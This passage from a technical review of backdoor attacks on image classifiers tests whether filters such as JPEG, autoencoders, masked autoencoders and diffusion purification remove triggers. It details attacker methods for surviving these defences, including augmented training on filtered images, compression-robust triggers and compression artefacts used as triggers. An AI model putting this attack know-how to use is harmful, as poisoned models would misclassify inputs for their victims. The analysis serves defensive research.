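It is unclear which filter causes the drop in accuracy on the signs. With ResNet18 at a poisoning rate of 3%, JPEG augmentation lowered accuracy to 93.72%, while autoencoder augmentation left it at 97.25%. With ResNet34, accuracy was lower with the autoencoder (94.61%) than with JPEG (96.92%). The main paper lists JPEG first and the supplement lists the autoencoder first, so one of the tables may have its headings swapped.

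Augmentation also raised the attack success rate (ASR) for VGG19 on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, but the ASR stayed low. At a poisoning rate of 1%, it was 0.40% without augmentation and at most 9% for every augmented attack.

### The missing test of the autoencoder

Hammoud and Ghanem say that augmented training can bypass both defences. For JPEG, they report the attack success rate (ASR) with the filter in place. For autoencoder augmentation, the caption indicates that their figures come from unfiltered images. The clean accuracy also suggests this, since it is about 94%, whereas the autoencoder seems to have lowered it to about 83% in the test without augmented training.

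The ASR of 93.63% for autoencoder augmentation at a poisoning rate of 1% therefore shows that the intact trigger still works after training on reconstructed images, but not that it works on images passed through the autoencoder. That second claim relies on an analogy with JPEG, which could fail if the autoencoder's code is too short to keep any of the trigger's frequencies. The size of the code is not reported.

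There is some indirect evidence that autoencoders leave a usable trace of a faint pattern that covers the whole picture. In *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack*, Li, Zhai and colleagues (2020) tested a CIFAR-10 trigger made from a universal adversarial perturbation, which is a single pattern computed to mislead a clean network on many pictures. The attacker had not prepared for a filter, but VGG-19 still gave the target label to 11.6% of the triggered pictures, and ResNet-34 to 4.5%, when a convolutional autoencoder processed the pictures first.

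Clean accuracy with the autoencoder was 84.0% and 85.9%. If the errors were spread evenly over the classes, slightly less than 2% of pictures would be misclassified into the target class. The actual share was about 10 points higher for VGG-19 and 3 points higher for ResNet-34, which suggests that part of the pattern got through. A network trained on reconstructions might respond to it much more strongly. The evidence is limited, because the pattern was not a frequency trigger and was designed to affect even a clean network.

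### Whether the clean pictures were compressed too

Hammoud and Ghanem describe training on filtered versions of the poisoned pictures but don't say whether they also filtered any clean ones. If they didn't, every filtered picture in the training set had the target label. JPEG leaves traces, such as faint edges between its 8 by 8 blocks, and the network could have learned to associate these traces, rather than what remained of the trigger, with the target label.

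In *Backdoor Attacks under Lossy Compression*, Li and colleagues tested two attacks that deliberately use compression artefacts as the trigger. On CIFAR-10, the attacks succeeded only 23% and 27% of the time when the clean images went through the same compression, a setting neither attack was designed for.

A network that had learned this shortcut would be useless to an attacker who wants to stay hidden. If the victim compressed inputs with JPEG before classifying them, the network would assign the target label to clean images too. The attack success rate would be high, but the victim would see the classifier fail on clean images.

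If the 10-point drop refers to the augmented model itself, the reported accuracy rules out the extreme case for JPEG. The model's clean accuracy under compression is then about 84%, so it mislabels about 16% of all pictures. Even if every error gave the target label to a picture from another class, that would be 16 out of 90, or 18%, of the pictures outside the target class. The ASR is above 80%, so at least 62 points of it must come from the trigger. By the inequality above, D is at least 0.62 at that level of compression, so JPEG left most triggered pictures distinguishable from clean ones.

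The network may still rely partly on a shortcut, associating blur or block edges with the target label. This might explain the lower accuracy on traffic signs, since such a network would mislabel clean photographs that happen to be blurred. One could test this by giving the model compressed pictures without a trigger and counting how many receive the target label, but Hammoud and Ghanem don't report this number.

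An attacker can prevent the shortcut by adding compressed clean pictures with their correct labels to the training set. This adds the term Σ ℓ(f(J(x)), y) to the loss and forces the network to rely on whatever distinguishes J(x′) from J(x). This is easy for an attacker who trains the model, but one who only supplies data doesn't control the victim's clean pictures and would have to plant correctly labelled compressed ones among them.

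### Triggers that survive flipping and shrinking

Li, Zhai and colleagues tested augmented training more thoroughly, though with visible triggers and different filters. One filter, Flip, mirrors the picture. The other, ShrinkPad, shrinks it by a few pixels and places it at a random position on a black background of the original size. The black border could itself become a trigger if it appeared only on poisoned pictures, so they transformed the clean training pictures as well.

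They had noticed that ordinary backdoors are narrow. When they moved a 3 by 3 patch by two or three pixels, the ASR fell from 100% to below 50%, although the patch was still complete and visible. To broaden the response, the attacker minimises an average over random transformations T with settings θ:

L = Σ ℓ(f(x), y) + E_θ [ Σ ℓ(f(T_θ(x′)), t) ]

Here E_θ is the average over the possible settings. Computing it exactly would require every version of every poisoned picture, so the attacker draws one random setting each time training uses that picture. The clean pictures enter the first sum unchanged or, as in the tests against filters, with random transformations of their own.

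The table shows the results for ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10. The patch attack uses a small solid square, and the blended attack uses a semi-transparent version of the same square. The label-consistent attack poisons only images that already belong to the target class, so their labels remain correct.

| Attack | Training | ASR, no filter | ASR, Flip | ASR, ShrinkPad by 4 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | Ordinary | 100.0% | 0.8% | 1.5% |
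| Patch | Augmented | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Blended | Ordinary | 100.0% | 0.8% | 1.8% |
| Blended | Augmented | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.5% |
| Label-consistent | Ordinary | 98.7% | 98.8% | 4.8% |
| Label-consistent | Augmented | 96.4% | 97.3% | 98.7% |

Flip had no effect on the ordinary label-consistent attack because the attack's trigger is symmetrical. In every other case, the filters looked like near-perfect defences until the attacker trained on filtered images.

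The same researchers examined which internal channels contributed most to the output for 100 pictures. In the ordinary patch model, a transformed triggered picture used much the same channels as a clean one. In the augmented model, it used much the same channels as an untransformed triggered picture. The transformation had changed the trigger without removing it, and augmentation trained the network to treat the changed version like the original.

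These results can't be assumed to hold for JPEG or autoencoders, which discard information. Mirroring a picture loses no information and shrinking it slightly loses little, so D stays close to 1 and the attacker always has something to train on. The attacks also poisoned far more of the training data than Hammoud and Ghanem's did. The patch attack altered 25% of the training pictures, the blended attack 20%, and the label-consistent attack a quarter of the target class, which is 2.5% of CIFAR-10.

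Li, Zhai and colleagues tested an autoencoder against the ordinary versions of these attacks. It reduced the attacks' ASRs to between 1.7% and 2.7% and lowered clean accuracy by 5 to 7 points. But they tried the augmented attacks only against flipping and shrinking, so their work leaves the same gap for autoencoders as Hammoud and Ghanem's.

Other researchers, including Xue, Wang and colleagues in *Compression-Resistant Backdoor Attack against Deep Neural Networks* (2023), have designed backdoors to resist compression. Li and colleagues point out that such attacks typically require the attacker to take part in training, for example by changing the loss. More attackers can add filtered pictures to a dataset, because this requires less control. But it may not work if the attacker doesn't control the training process, because the victim may then compress all the pictures, including the clean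 ones.

### The precedent of adversarial examples

Das, Shanbhogue and colleagues had already proposed JPEG as a defence against adversarial examples in *Keeping the Bad Guys Out* (2017). An adversarial example is a picture with a small change computed to make a trained network give a wrong answer. The network has no backdoor, and the attacker does not interfere with its training. Hammoud and Ghanem cite the success of compression and autoencoders against adversarial examples when they introduce their own defences.

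To compute such a disturbance, attackers usually follow the gradient of the classifier's error. JPEG hinders this because it rounds coefficients. A small change in a coefficient normally leaves the rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and gives no direction for improvement. Li and colleagues list several ways attackers have got around this. Shin and Song's *JPEG-Resistant Adversarial Images* (2017) used a differentiable approximation of JPEG. For filters that vary, Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues introduced expectation over transformation in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2018). Their attacker optimises the disturbance for its average effect over many random versions of the picture, much as Li, Zhai and colleagues average over transformations in training.

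The comparison has limits, since Li and colleagues note that an adversarial example has to fool a fixed classifier immediately, while a poisoned image has to create an association that a later network will learn. An attacker who trains the victim's model has an easier task in one respect, because they don't need the filter's gradient. Augmented training adjusts the network's parameters and treats the filtered image as ordinary input. A filter that resists adversarial examples only because attackers can't calculate its gradient would therefore not protect against this kind of backdoor.

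### Keeping the filter secret

A victim can choose a filter after receiving the model and keep it secret. Li, Zhai and colleagues (2021) write in *Backdoor Attack in the Physical World* that attackers can easily adapt to a known transformation but usually know nothing about how the victim will process images. The paper's solution is to train on a range of common transformations. For JPEG, an attacker can cover the whole useful range by choosing quality factors and colour settings at random.

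The attacker's guess need not be exact. The same researchers printed CIFAR-10 pictures with a patch trigger and photographed them from different distances. In the photographs they show, the model trained with random flips and shrinking always returned the target label, while the ordinary backdoored model never did. Photographing the prints also changes brightness, sharpness and angle, which the attacker had not simulated. However, the demonstration was small and used a visible patch, and a faint frequency trigger might not survive printing.

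A defence can still work if it transforms images beyond the range the attacker trained on. In *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack*, the augmented attacks were trained on images shrunk by up to 4 pixels. Their attack success rates (ASRs) stayed high when the defender shrank images by up to 4 pixels, but dropped sharply beyond that. When the defender shrank images by 4 pixels and the attacker trained on a smaller range, the ASRs of the patch and blended attacks rose from almost zero to nearly 100% as the attacker's range approached 4 pixels.

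A defender can strengthen the transformation only until the loss of clean accuracy becomes unacceptable. Shrinking images by 4 pixels lowered VGG-19's accuracy in the patch test from 91.9% to 87.6%. An attacker can estimate how much loss a victim would tolerate and train on transformations up to that strength. Hammoud and Ghanem's attacker, for instance, trained on JPEG-compressed images and kept an ASR above 80% even when compression had lowered the victim's clean accuracy by 10 points.

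Secrecy can help more with autoencoders, because two of them can discard different details while reducing accuracy by the same amount. The closest evidence comes from learned compressors. Li and colleagues optimised a trigger on traffic signs to survive one such compressor, Cheng-2020, and reached an attack success rate (ASR) of 67.53%, compared with 23.54% for the original trigger. When they used the same optimised trigger with a different compressor, ELIC, the ASR fell to 11.07%, while clean accuracy fell from 94.19% to 90.07%.

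This suggests that a secret autoencoder could defeat an attacker who prepared for the wrong one. But the attacker had prepared for only one compressor and adapted the trigger, not the network. The natural response would be to train the network on images rebuilt by many different autoencoders, but neither Hammoud and Ghanem nor Li and colleagues report such a test.

### Random filters

The defender can also choose a random setting for each picture. ShrinkPad already does this by placing the shrunken picture at a random position, but the augmented attacks still succeeded at least 90% of the time on both networks when it shrank pictures by 4 pixels. Randomness doesn't help the defender if the attacker trains over the same range of settings.

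Augmentation makes the backdoor harder to learn, because the network has to recognise more versions of the trigger from the same number of examples. With VGG-19 and no filter, it lowered the ASR of the label-consistent attack, which had the fewest poisoned pictures, from 95.6% to 86.0%. Li, Zhai and colleagues found that the ASR fell further as they widened the range of shrinking, and they attribute the drop to the small number of poisoned pictures. The patch and blended attacks had many more poisoned pictures and were hardly affected.

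Randomness also has to change the trigger enough to disable it. When the same researchers added random noise to pictures with an ordinary patch trigger, the ASR stayed at 100% even with noise of 20 on a scale of 0 to 255, while clean accuracy fell from 94.1% to 36.4%.

### Changing the kind of filter

A victim could replace JPEG with an autoencoder, or use another operation that the attacker didn't include in training. Hammoud and Ghanem trained models on JPEG-compressed images, on autoencoder reconstructions and on both, but they don't report how a model trained for one filter performs against the other. Such a test would show whether the two filters leave similar traces of the trigger. If they do, an attacker could train only for the filter that needs less computation.

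An attacker can train for several filters at once. If 500 poisoned pictures are divided equally to prepare for four filters, each filter gets 100 and the other 100 carry the intact trigger. Training on 100 intact pictures gave ResNet18 an ASR of 72.31% when it had no other versions to learn. Under outsourced training, the attacker can make more copies, as long as clean accuracy doesn't suffer as it did on the traffic signs. An attacker who can plant only a few hundred pictures has to choose which filters to prepare for, so an unexpected filter is more likely to stop the backdoor. Large generative models that redraw the picture would require more computation from the attacker, since every training copy would have to pass through one.

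## Tests with triggers designed to survive compression

Augmented training changes what the network learns but keeps the same trigger. An attacker can instead redesign the trigger so that more of it gets through the filter. This suits attackers who only supply data, because it doesn't require changing how the victim trains the network.

### Moving the trigger to lower frequencies

JPEG and autoencoders preserve low frequencies best, so the obvious step is to put the trigger there. Zeng and colleagues built such a trigger in 2021 with a low-pass filter. They wanted to evade a spectral detector, but the smoothing should also help a trigger survive compression. However, Gao and colleagues point out that the smooth trigger leaves visible artefacts.

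*Checkerboard* (2026) shows another drawback, which is that networks learn low-frequency triggers less easily. The attack adds a fixed pattern to pictures that already belong to the target class, so their labels remain correct. To choose the pattern, the paper measures how far a pattern δ of strength α moves pictures relative to their natural variation:

separability = (α²/2) δᵀΣ⁻¹δ = (α²/2) Σᵢ dᵢ²/λᵢ

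Σ on its own is the covariance matrix of the pixels, dᵢ is the amount of the pattern that lies in principal component i, and λᵢ is that component's variance in natural pictures. A component with a variance of 4 counts a hundred times as much as one with a variance of 400. A linear autoencoder keeps the components with the largest variance, so it first drops the patterns that stand out most.

The attacker doesn't know Σ, so the paper assumes that neighbouring pixels tend to be alike. It also requires the pattern to change red, green and blue equally, because a colour pattern might not be a reliable cue for every kind of network. Under these two conditions, the best pattern raises and lowers alternate pixels in a chessboard layout. With a strength of 10 on a scale of 0 to 255, poisoning 20 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 pictures gave an attack success rate (ASR) of 95.72%. On IN-100, a set of 100 ImageNet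 classes, poisoning 520 pictures with a strength of 16 gave 83.76%. Both figures are averages of five runs.

A coarser version alternates squares of 2 by 2 pixels, which halves the frequency. On CIFAR-10, with the same 20 pictures and strength, its ASR was only 33.93%. The filter tests therefore used more pictures for the coarse pattern, 100 on CIFAR-10 and 650 on IN-100. Each cell below gives the ASR at the training strength, then the ASR with the trigger strengthened at test time to 20 on CIFAR-10 and 24 on IN-100.

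| JPEG quality | CIFAR-10, fine | CIFAR-10, coarse | IN-100, fine | IN-100, coarse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.85% / 0.95% | 3.10% / 52.67% | 0.12% / 0.11% | 20.66% / 67.86% |
| 75 | 0.80% / 0.78% | 23.87% / 94.64% | 0.21% / 0.20% | 31.61% / 82.53% |
| 85 | 0.64% / 0.64% | 47.54% / 98.44% | 0.16% / 0.15% | 40.83% / 85.67% |
| 95 | 44.77% / 89.17% | 52.81% / 98.01% | 53.68% / 75.96% | 50.12% / 87.96% |

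JPEG at qualities 50 to 85 stopped the fine pattern completely, even at the higher strength. The coarse pattern got through, but it succeeded most of the time only at the higher strength. An error of 20 in every pixel gives a peak signal-to-noise ratio of about 22 decibels, compared with 40.9 for FTrojan on CIFAR-10, so this trigger is much stronger. On IN-100 the attacker also had to alter half of the target class's 1,300 pictures. The coarse and fine patterns differ in both frequency and number of poisoned pictures, and the filter tests don't separate the two effects.

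The second test applies the DCT to the picture, sets a square of k by k coefficients at the high-frequency end to zero and reverses the transform:

| k | CIFAR-10, fine | CIFAR-10, coarse | IN-100, fine | IN-100, coarse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 47.64% / 95.53% | 36.98% / 92.94% | 50.25% / 86.34% | 45.58% / 87.69% |
| 4 | 1.18% / 3.84% | 51.54% / 97.76% | 15.58% / 39.56% | 40.38% / 84.57% |
| 8 | 0.55% / 0.46% | 47.91% / 92.61% | 2.33% / 5.60% | 35.91% / 83.51% |
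| 12 | 0.67% / 0.74% | 37.46% / 90.93% | 0.51% / 0.58% | 33.83% / 81.67% |
| 16 | 0.69% / 0.70% | 25.31% / 88.43% | 0.42% / 0.53% | 30.66% / 82.01% |

With k = 4, the filter deletes 16 of the 1,024 coefficients in each channel of a CIFAR-10 image, and clean accuracy stays at 94.72%. Those 16 coefficients hold about 81% of the fine pattern's energy, and the ASR falls to 1.18%. A defender who knew that the trigger was in this corner of the spectrum could remove it with almost no loss of clean accuracy. The coarse pattern has most of its energy near the middle of the spectrum, so even k = 16, which deletes a quarter of all coefficients, removes only about 17% of the pattern's energy.

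Small differences between rows probably mean little. On CIFAR-10, the filter barely changes the coarse pattern at k = 2 or k = 4, yet the ASR at the training strength was 36.98% in one case and 51.54% in the other.

The JPEG results for the fine pattern are harder to explain. In a smooth 8 by 8 block, a chessboard of strength 10 gives the highest-frequency brightness coefficient a value of about 66. At quality 85 the usual step for this coefficient is 30, so the decoder should return 60, nearly the full value. By the q/2 condition, the coefficient should survive even at quality 50. *Checkerboard* attributes the trigger's failure to JPEG's suppression of high frequencies, but the usual tables would leave much of this trigger in place. The software may have used other tables, or the network may not have responded to a slightly distorted pattern. The DCT test is better evidence for the role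 of frequency, because the filter's effect on the trigger is known exactly.

The victim seems to have trained on filtered pictures too, because CIFAR-10 models still had 88% clean accuracy with a filter that replaced each pixel with the average of a 5 by 5 square. That filter would badly hurt a network trained only on sharp pictures. If the victim did train on filtered pictures, the networks could have learned whatever the filters left of the fine pattern, but they did not learn it from 20 examples.

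### Compressing the whole dataset before training

Li and colleagues study a setting in which compression is an ordinary part of distributing data. The attacker publishes a dataset as compressed files, and the victim decodes them and trains a network. The attacker can choose the encoder's settings but cannot change the decoder, the network or the training procedure. Compression affects the trigger in much the same way as if the victim filtered every training picture.

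The main comparison covered three existing attacks: FTrojan; WaNet, which warps the picture slightly; and BppAttack, which reduces the number of colour levels. The main codec was Mbt-2018, a learned compressor and thus a kind of autoencoder. The table gives the ASR for ResNet18 on pictures resized to 64 by 64 pixels, with both clean and poisoned pictures compressed.

| Attack | Poisoning rate | CIFAR-10, learned codec | CIFAR-10, JPEG | Traffic signs, learned codec | Traffic signs, JPEG |
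|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FTrojan | 5% | 12.53% | 10.82% | 30.61% | 30.02% |
| BppAttack | 20% | 44.17% | 43.92% | 42.25% | 43.23% |
| WaNet | 10% | 77.58% | 73.29% | 72.32% | 71.97% |
| Compression-adapted | 5% | 100.00% | 97.23% | 100.00% | 99.79% |

FTrojan's 12.53% ASR on CIFAR-10 may overstate how well the attack survived. With the learned codec, its ASR across four networks was between 10.7% and 12.5%. Each class makes up 10% of CIFAR-10, so a useless trigger would have about the same ASR if pictures already in the target class were counted. On traffic signs, a single class is a much smaller share of the pictures, so an ASR of 30% means that part of the attack survived.

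The surviving attacks also reduce accuracy. With the learned codec, a clean ResNet18 scored 93.57% on CIFAR-10, while the BppAttack model scored 88.03% and the WaNet model 84.72%. When compression weakens a trigger, the poisoned images probably act partly as ordinary mislabelled examples, and these two attacks mislabel a tenth or more of the dataset.

Li and colleagues' own trigger, in the last row of the table, comes from the compression. The encoder preserves detail unevenly across a poisoned picture, and the network learns that unevenness as the trigger. With the learned codec, the trigger lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by only 0.29 points. The ASR was still 98.91% when the poisoning rate was reduced from 5% to 2%.

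The same researchers also rescued FTrojan by making the encoder preserve more fine detail in the poisoned pictures. This raised its ASR on CIFAR-10 from 12.53% to 94.91%. They then compressed the traffic signs a second time, with ordinary JPEG:

| Trigger | No second compression | Quality 50 | Quality 75 | Quality 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adapted, coarser pattern | 100.00% | 79.59% | 95.65% | 97.08% |
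| Adapted, finer pattern | 100.00% | 73.27% | 88.87% | 96.57% |
| Rescued FTrojan | 89.34% | 10.83% | 17.87% | 25.56% |

The rescued FTrojan fails again because the second encoder does not specifically preserve its detail. The adapted trigger mostly survives, even though the attacker did not control the second compression. Quality 50 weakens it most but also lowers clean accuracy by 6 to 9 points. With the finer pattern, clean accuracy falls from 99.13% to 90.02%, and nearly three quarters of the attacks still succeed.

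Smoothing gave similar results. When the victim blurred all training pictures with a 7 by 7 Gaussian filter, the ASR was 96.21% for the coarser pattern and 80.73% for the finer one. The coarser pattern is more robust, but Li and colleagues' linear detector recognises it more easily.

### Why FTrojan fails where augmented training succeeds

FTrojan's failure seems to contradict Hammoud and Ghanem's result. In both experiments the network trains on compressed poisoned pictures, yet their backdoor works on compressed inputs more than 80% of the time and FTrojan hardly works at all on CIFAR-10. The conditions differ in several ways:

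| | Hammoud and Ghanem's augmented attack | FTrojan in the test by Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Who trains the network | Attacker | Victim |
| Trigger | Selected frequencies in red, green and blue | Two frequencies in the colour channels |
| Poisoned pictures in training | Intact and compressed | Compressed only |
| Clean pictures in training | Intact; compressed copies not reported | Compressed |
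| ASR with JPEG on CIFAR-10 | Above 80% | 10.82% |

The number of poisoned pictures is unlikely to be the reason, since FTrojan had a poisoning rate of 5%.

The best-supported explanation is that less of FTrojan's pattern survives compression. FTrojan alters only colour, which JPEG compresses more heavily than brightness, while Hammoud and Ghanem's trigger can also change brightness. FTrojan worked once the encoder preserved more fine detail, which fits this explanation. But when Li and colleagues kept this special encoding and removed FTrojan's pattern, the ASR fell from 83.77% to 42.13%, and when they removed both, it fell to 0.43%. The network had evidently learned partly from the encoding, so the result doesn't show how much FTrojan's own pattern contributes.

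A low ASR also doesn't prove that the codec erased the trigger. When three networks were trained on the same kind of compressed CIFAR-10 data, WaNet's ASR was 77.58% with ResNet18, 28.05% with SENet and 16.74% with MobileNetV2. Enough of the trigger survived for ResNet18 to learn it, though the other two networks mostly didn't. Some of FTrojan's pattern may likewise remain in the compressed images but be too weak for networks to learn through ordinary training.

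Intact copies of the trigger might help with that. In augmented training, the network can learn the strong original pattern first and then extend its response to the weaker compressed version, whereas in Li and colleagues' test it is trained only on the weak version. Neither study tests this explanation. A follow-up could add uncompressed poisoned pictures to FTrojan's training set and measure whether the ASR on compressed inputs rises.

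Control over training may also matter. Hammoud and Ghanem's attacker can choose frequencies to which the victim's network is sensitive, check the result and train again. FTrojan doesn't need such control when the pictures are uncompressed, but it might when compression leaves only a remnant of the trigger. This is also untested, as is Hammoud and Ghanem's trigger when the victim trains only on compressed pictures.

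The format of the clean pictures could also explain part of the gap. If Hammoud and Ghanem compressed only the poisoned pictures, their network could use compression traces as an extra cue. On traffic signs, Li and colleagues replaced half or all of the compressed clean pictures with uncompressed ones. The ASR was still between 88.71% and 90.02% for the rescued FTrojan and 100% for the adapted trigger. They did not try this with the ordinary FTrojan, where an extra cue would matter most.

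### When compression itself is the trigger

Some attackers use compression artefacts as the trigger. In *Everyone Can Attack*, Yang, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) saved the poisoned pictures as JPEG or WebP files and gave them the target label, leaving the clean pictures without the extra compression. The attacker needs only an ordinary image editor and access to part of the data. With 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, the attack success rate was 100% and clean accuracy was 96%. At a compression quality of 30, about 50 poisoned pictures were enough for a success rate close to 100%.

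The backdoor transferred between file formats to some extent. A CIFAR-10 model trained on WebP traces gave the target label to 92% of JPEG pictures, but a model trained on JPEG traces gave it to only 41% of WebP pictures. Yang and colleagues think that WebP's fainter artefacts are harder to learn, and that a network that has learned them also recognises JPEG's stronger ones.

Duan, Hua and colleagues (*Conditional Backdoor Attack via JPEG Compression*) assume an attacker who controls training. They optimise JPEG's quantisation tables together with the classifier, so that the network responds to JPEG compression in general rather than to one setting. The attack success rate was above 97.5% at quality 90 and above 99% at the lower qualities tested, down to 10. When the tables were instead fixed at quality 90 during training, the backdoor worked equally well at that quality but much less reliably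 at others.

Both attacks rely on a difference between compressed and uncompressed pictures. If the victim compresses the whole dataset before training, the clean pictures acquire the same traces and keep their correct labels. In Yang and colleagues' attack, if J is the compression and x a picture, the network is then trained on J(x) with the correct label and J(J(x)) with the target label. A second compression with the same settings changes very little, so the network has almost no trigger to learn. Different settings would leave a larger difference.

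Compression applied to every picture can remove the cue only if it comes after the poisoning. The face photographs in CelebA are already JPEG files, yet Yang and colleagues reached an ASR of 100% by compressing the poisoned ones again. The earlier compression did not prevent the attack because the extra compression still distinguished the poisoned pictures from the rest.

When Li and colleagues compressed every CelebA picture after the poisoning, the ASR was 30.84% for Yang and colleagues' attack and 28.62% for a version of Duan and colleagues' attack. Both attacks probably failed almost completely, because the model seems to assign about 28% of pictures to the target class anyway. Duan and colleagues got exactly 28.08% on CelebA with each of three false triggers (JPEG 2000, colour quantisation and random noise), and such different disturbances are unlikely to give identical rates for any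 other reason. On CIFAR-10, where the model should assign about 10% of pictures to the target class anyway, the two attacks kept somewhat more of their effect, with ASRs of 23% and 27%.

The result applies less to Duan and colleagues' original attack. Li and colleagues replaced the joint optimisation with a fixed JPEG step because their attacker supplies only data. An attacker who controls training, as Duan and colleagues assume, can keep the clean training pictures uncompressed. The victim may then compress pictures only after receiving the model, which activates the backdoor instead of removing it.

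Clean pictures would then receive the target label too, and Duan and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary users could set off the backdoor by accident. They propose a version that responds only when a picture contains a secret trigger and has then been JPEG-compressed, and report that it works. A victim who compresses all inputs as a defence would always meet the second condition, so the attacker would only need to add the secret trigger.

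## Tests of masked-autoencoder and diffusion reconstruction

A plain autoencoder has to be powerful enough to rebuild clean pictures well, but not so powerful that it also rebuilds the trigger. In *Towards Effective and Robust Neural Trojan Defenses via Input Filtering*, Do, Harikumar and colleagues (2022) tried to strike this balance with a variational autoencoder trained to preserve the classifier's correct answer as well as the pixels.

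Other researchers have used large generative models trained on public image datasets. These models can fill damaged parts of an image with plausible content, so a defender can destroy more of the image before reconstructing it.

### Hiding squares and filling them in

A masked autoencoder is a network that has learned to fill in missing parts of pictures. Sun, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Mask and Restore*, took a public one trained on ImageNet. It divides a picture of 224 by 224 pixels into a grid of 14 by 14 squares, and can restore recognisable content when three quarters of the squares are hidden. Their defence, BDMAE, needs no access to the classifier except the labels it returns:

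1. It hides a random 75% of the squares, fills them in and asks the classifier for a label. It does this 25 times.
2. It gives each square two suspicion scores. One measures how much the restored square differs from the original, and the other how often hiding the square changes the label.
3. It refines each score in ten rounds by hiding connected groups of suspicious squares and checking whether the label changes.
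4. It replaces the most suspicious squares, at most a quarter of the picture, with restored content and leaves the rest alone.

A sticker is unrelated to the pixels around it, so when a mask covers it, the network fills the gap with background. The classifier still recognises the picture because most of it is the original.

Sun and colleagues poisoned 10% of the training pictures, mostly with small patches or icons. The table gives averages over these triggers for the larger of their two masked autoencoders:

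| Dataset | ASR before | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after | Accuracy on triggered pictures after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 99.0% | 93.3% | 92.7% | 91.1% |
| Traffic signs | 98.6% | 98.5% | 98.4% | 96.0% |
| ImageNet, 10 classes | 89.2% | 89.5% | 83.9% | 83.7% |
| ImageNet, 100 classes | 99.8% | 82.3% | 69.5% | 73.9% |

On small pictures the defence barely reduces accuracy, far less than the plain autoencoder seems to have done for Hammoud and Ghanem on CIFAR-10. With 100 ImageNet classes it reduces accuracy by 13 points, and triggered pictures are classified more accurately than clean ones. This is probably because the defence identifies the sticker as suspicious in a triggered picture, but hides something the classifier needs in a clean one. Each picture also requires about 50 reconstructions and nearly as many queries to the classifier, which becomes expensive if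 the victim pays a cloud service for each query.

A frequency trigger is present in every square, so no square stands out, and at least three quarters of the pattern stays in the final picture. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that they designed the method for local triggers. Yet it did worse than the much simpler ShrinkPad even against a faint local trigger, a noise patch of 15 by 15 pixels tested on the ten ImageNet classes. The ASR was 14 to 17% after the defence, compared with about 5% after ShrinkPad.

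Shi, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Black-box Backdoor Defense via Zero-shot Image Purification*, tested the masking defence against a trigger that blends a pattern into the whole image. On CIFAR-10, the ASR was 99.96% before the defence and 99.88% after. Against a patch, the same defence reduced the ASR from 99.98% to 1.12%.

### Degrading the whole picture and restoring it

A diffusion model learns to remove noise. In training, it receives pictures mixed with increasing amounts of random noise,

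x_t = √ᾱ_t · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

where x₀ is the picture, ε is noise and ᾱ_t falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the step number t rises. The network learns to estimate ε. To produce a picture, one starts from noise and removes a little of it at each step. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, turned this into a defence against adversarial examples called DiffPure, which adds a small amount of noise to a picture and then lets the model remove it.

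The defence of Shi and colleagues, ZIP, starts with a linear operation A, such as replacing each small square of pixels with its average. Let A† be the operation that enlarges the result to full size. Any picture x then splits into two parts:

x = A†A x + (x − A†A x)

Averaging keeps the first part, the coarse picture, and removes the second, the fine detail. Suppose the four pixels of a square are 10, 14, 20 and 16. The coarse part is 15 for each pixel, and the detail is −5, −1, 5 and 1. A trigger that adds 4 to two of the pixels and subtracts 4 from the other two leaves the average at 15, so it lies entirely in the detail. A trigger that adds 4 to all four raises the average to 19 and survives the averaging.

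ZIP discards the suspicious image's fine detail and uses a diffusion model to generate new detail. It starts from random noise, and at each step it replaces the coarse part of the generated image with the coarse part of the suspicious image, adjusted to the current noise level. In the last steps, ZIP relaxes this constraint so that the model can also correct the coarse part slightly. The classifier receives a sharp image with the right overall shapes, but textures such as fur or brickwork may not match the original.

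Averaging over larger squares moves more of the trigger into the part that ZIP discards. For FTrojan on CIFAR-10, averaging over 2-by-2-pixel squares leaves about 55% of the component at (15, 15), while 4-by-4 squares leave less than 1%. FIBA's low-frequency blend would mostly survive both. Shi and colleagues derive that, without the late relaxation, the restored picture contains the ideal clean picture, the coarse part of the trigger and an error confined to the fine detail. They expect the coarse part to be small because most triggers have strong high frequencies. Like JPEG and the plain autoencoder, ZIP therefore removes high-frequency triggers better than low-frequency ones.

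### Results on patches and blended pictures

Shi and colleagues tested ZIP with ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10, traffic signs and Imagenette, a set of ten ImageNet classes at 256 by 256 pixels. Each cell gives the clean accuracy and then the ASR:

| Dataset and trigger | No defence | Blur only | ZIP | Accuracy on triggered pictures, ZIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, patch | 82.31% / 99.98% | 58.19% / 21.78% | 78.97% / 5.53% | 79.10% |
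| CIFAR-10, blended | 80.26% / 99.96% | 55.91% / 3.04% | 72.62% / 7.75% | 57.98% |
| Signs, patch | 96.53% / 99.99% | 95.98% / 7.33% | 96.18% / 6.19% | 96.03% |
| Signs, blended | 96.58% / 99.89% | 93.68% / 11.07% | 95.74% / 8.53% | 81.27% |
| Imagenette, patch | 84.99% / 94.53% | 81.47% / 16.45% | 84.05% / 7.55% | 83.97% |
| Imagenette, blended | 86.14% / 99.85% | 78.95% / 79.41% | 81.42% / 8.35% | 78.36% |

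The blended trigger covers the whole picture, and ZIP stops it on all three datasets. For the signs at least, the remaining ASRs overstate the trigger's effect, because they seem to include pictures that already belong to the target class. Those pictures make up about 5.7% of the test set, so a trigger with no effect would still score about 6%.

On CIFAR-10, restoring the images recovers 17 to 21 of the percentage points of accuracy lost to blurring alone. But on both CIFAR-10 and the sign images, accuracy is still about 15 points lower on purified images that had the blended trigger than on purified clean ones. Patch triggers cause no such gap. Either the blended pattern permanently hid some of the image content, or part of the pattern remains after purification.

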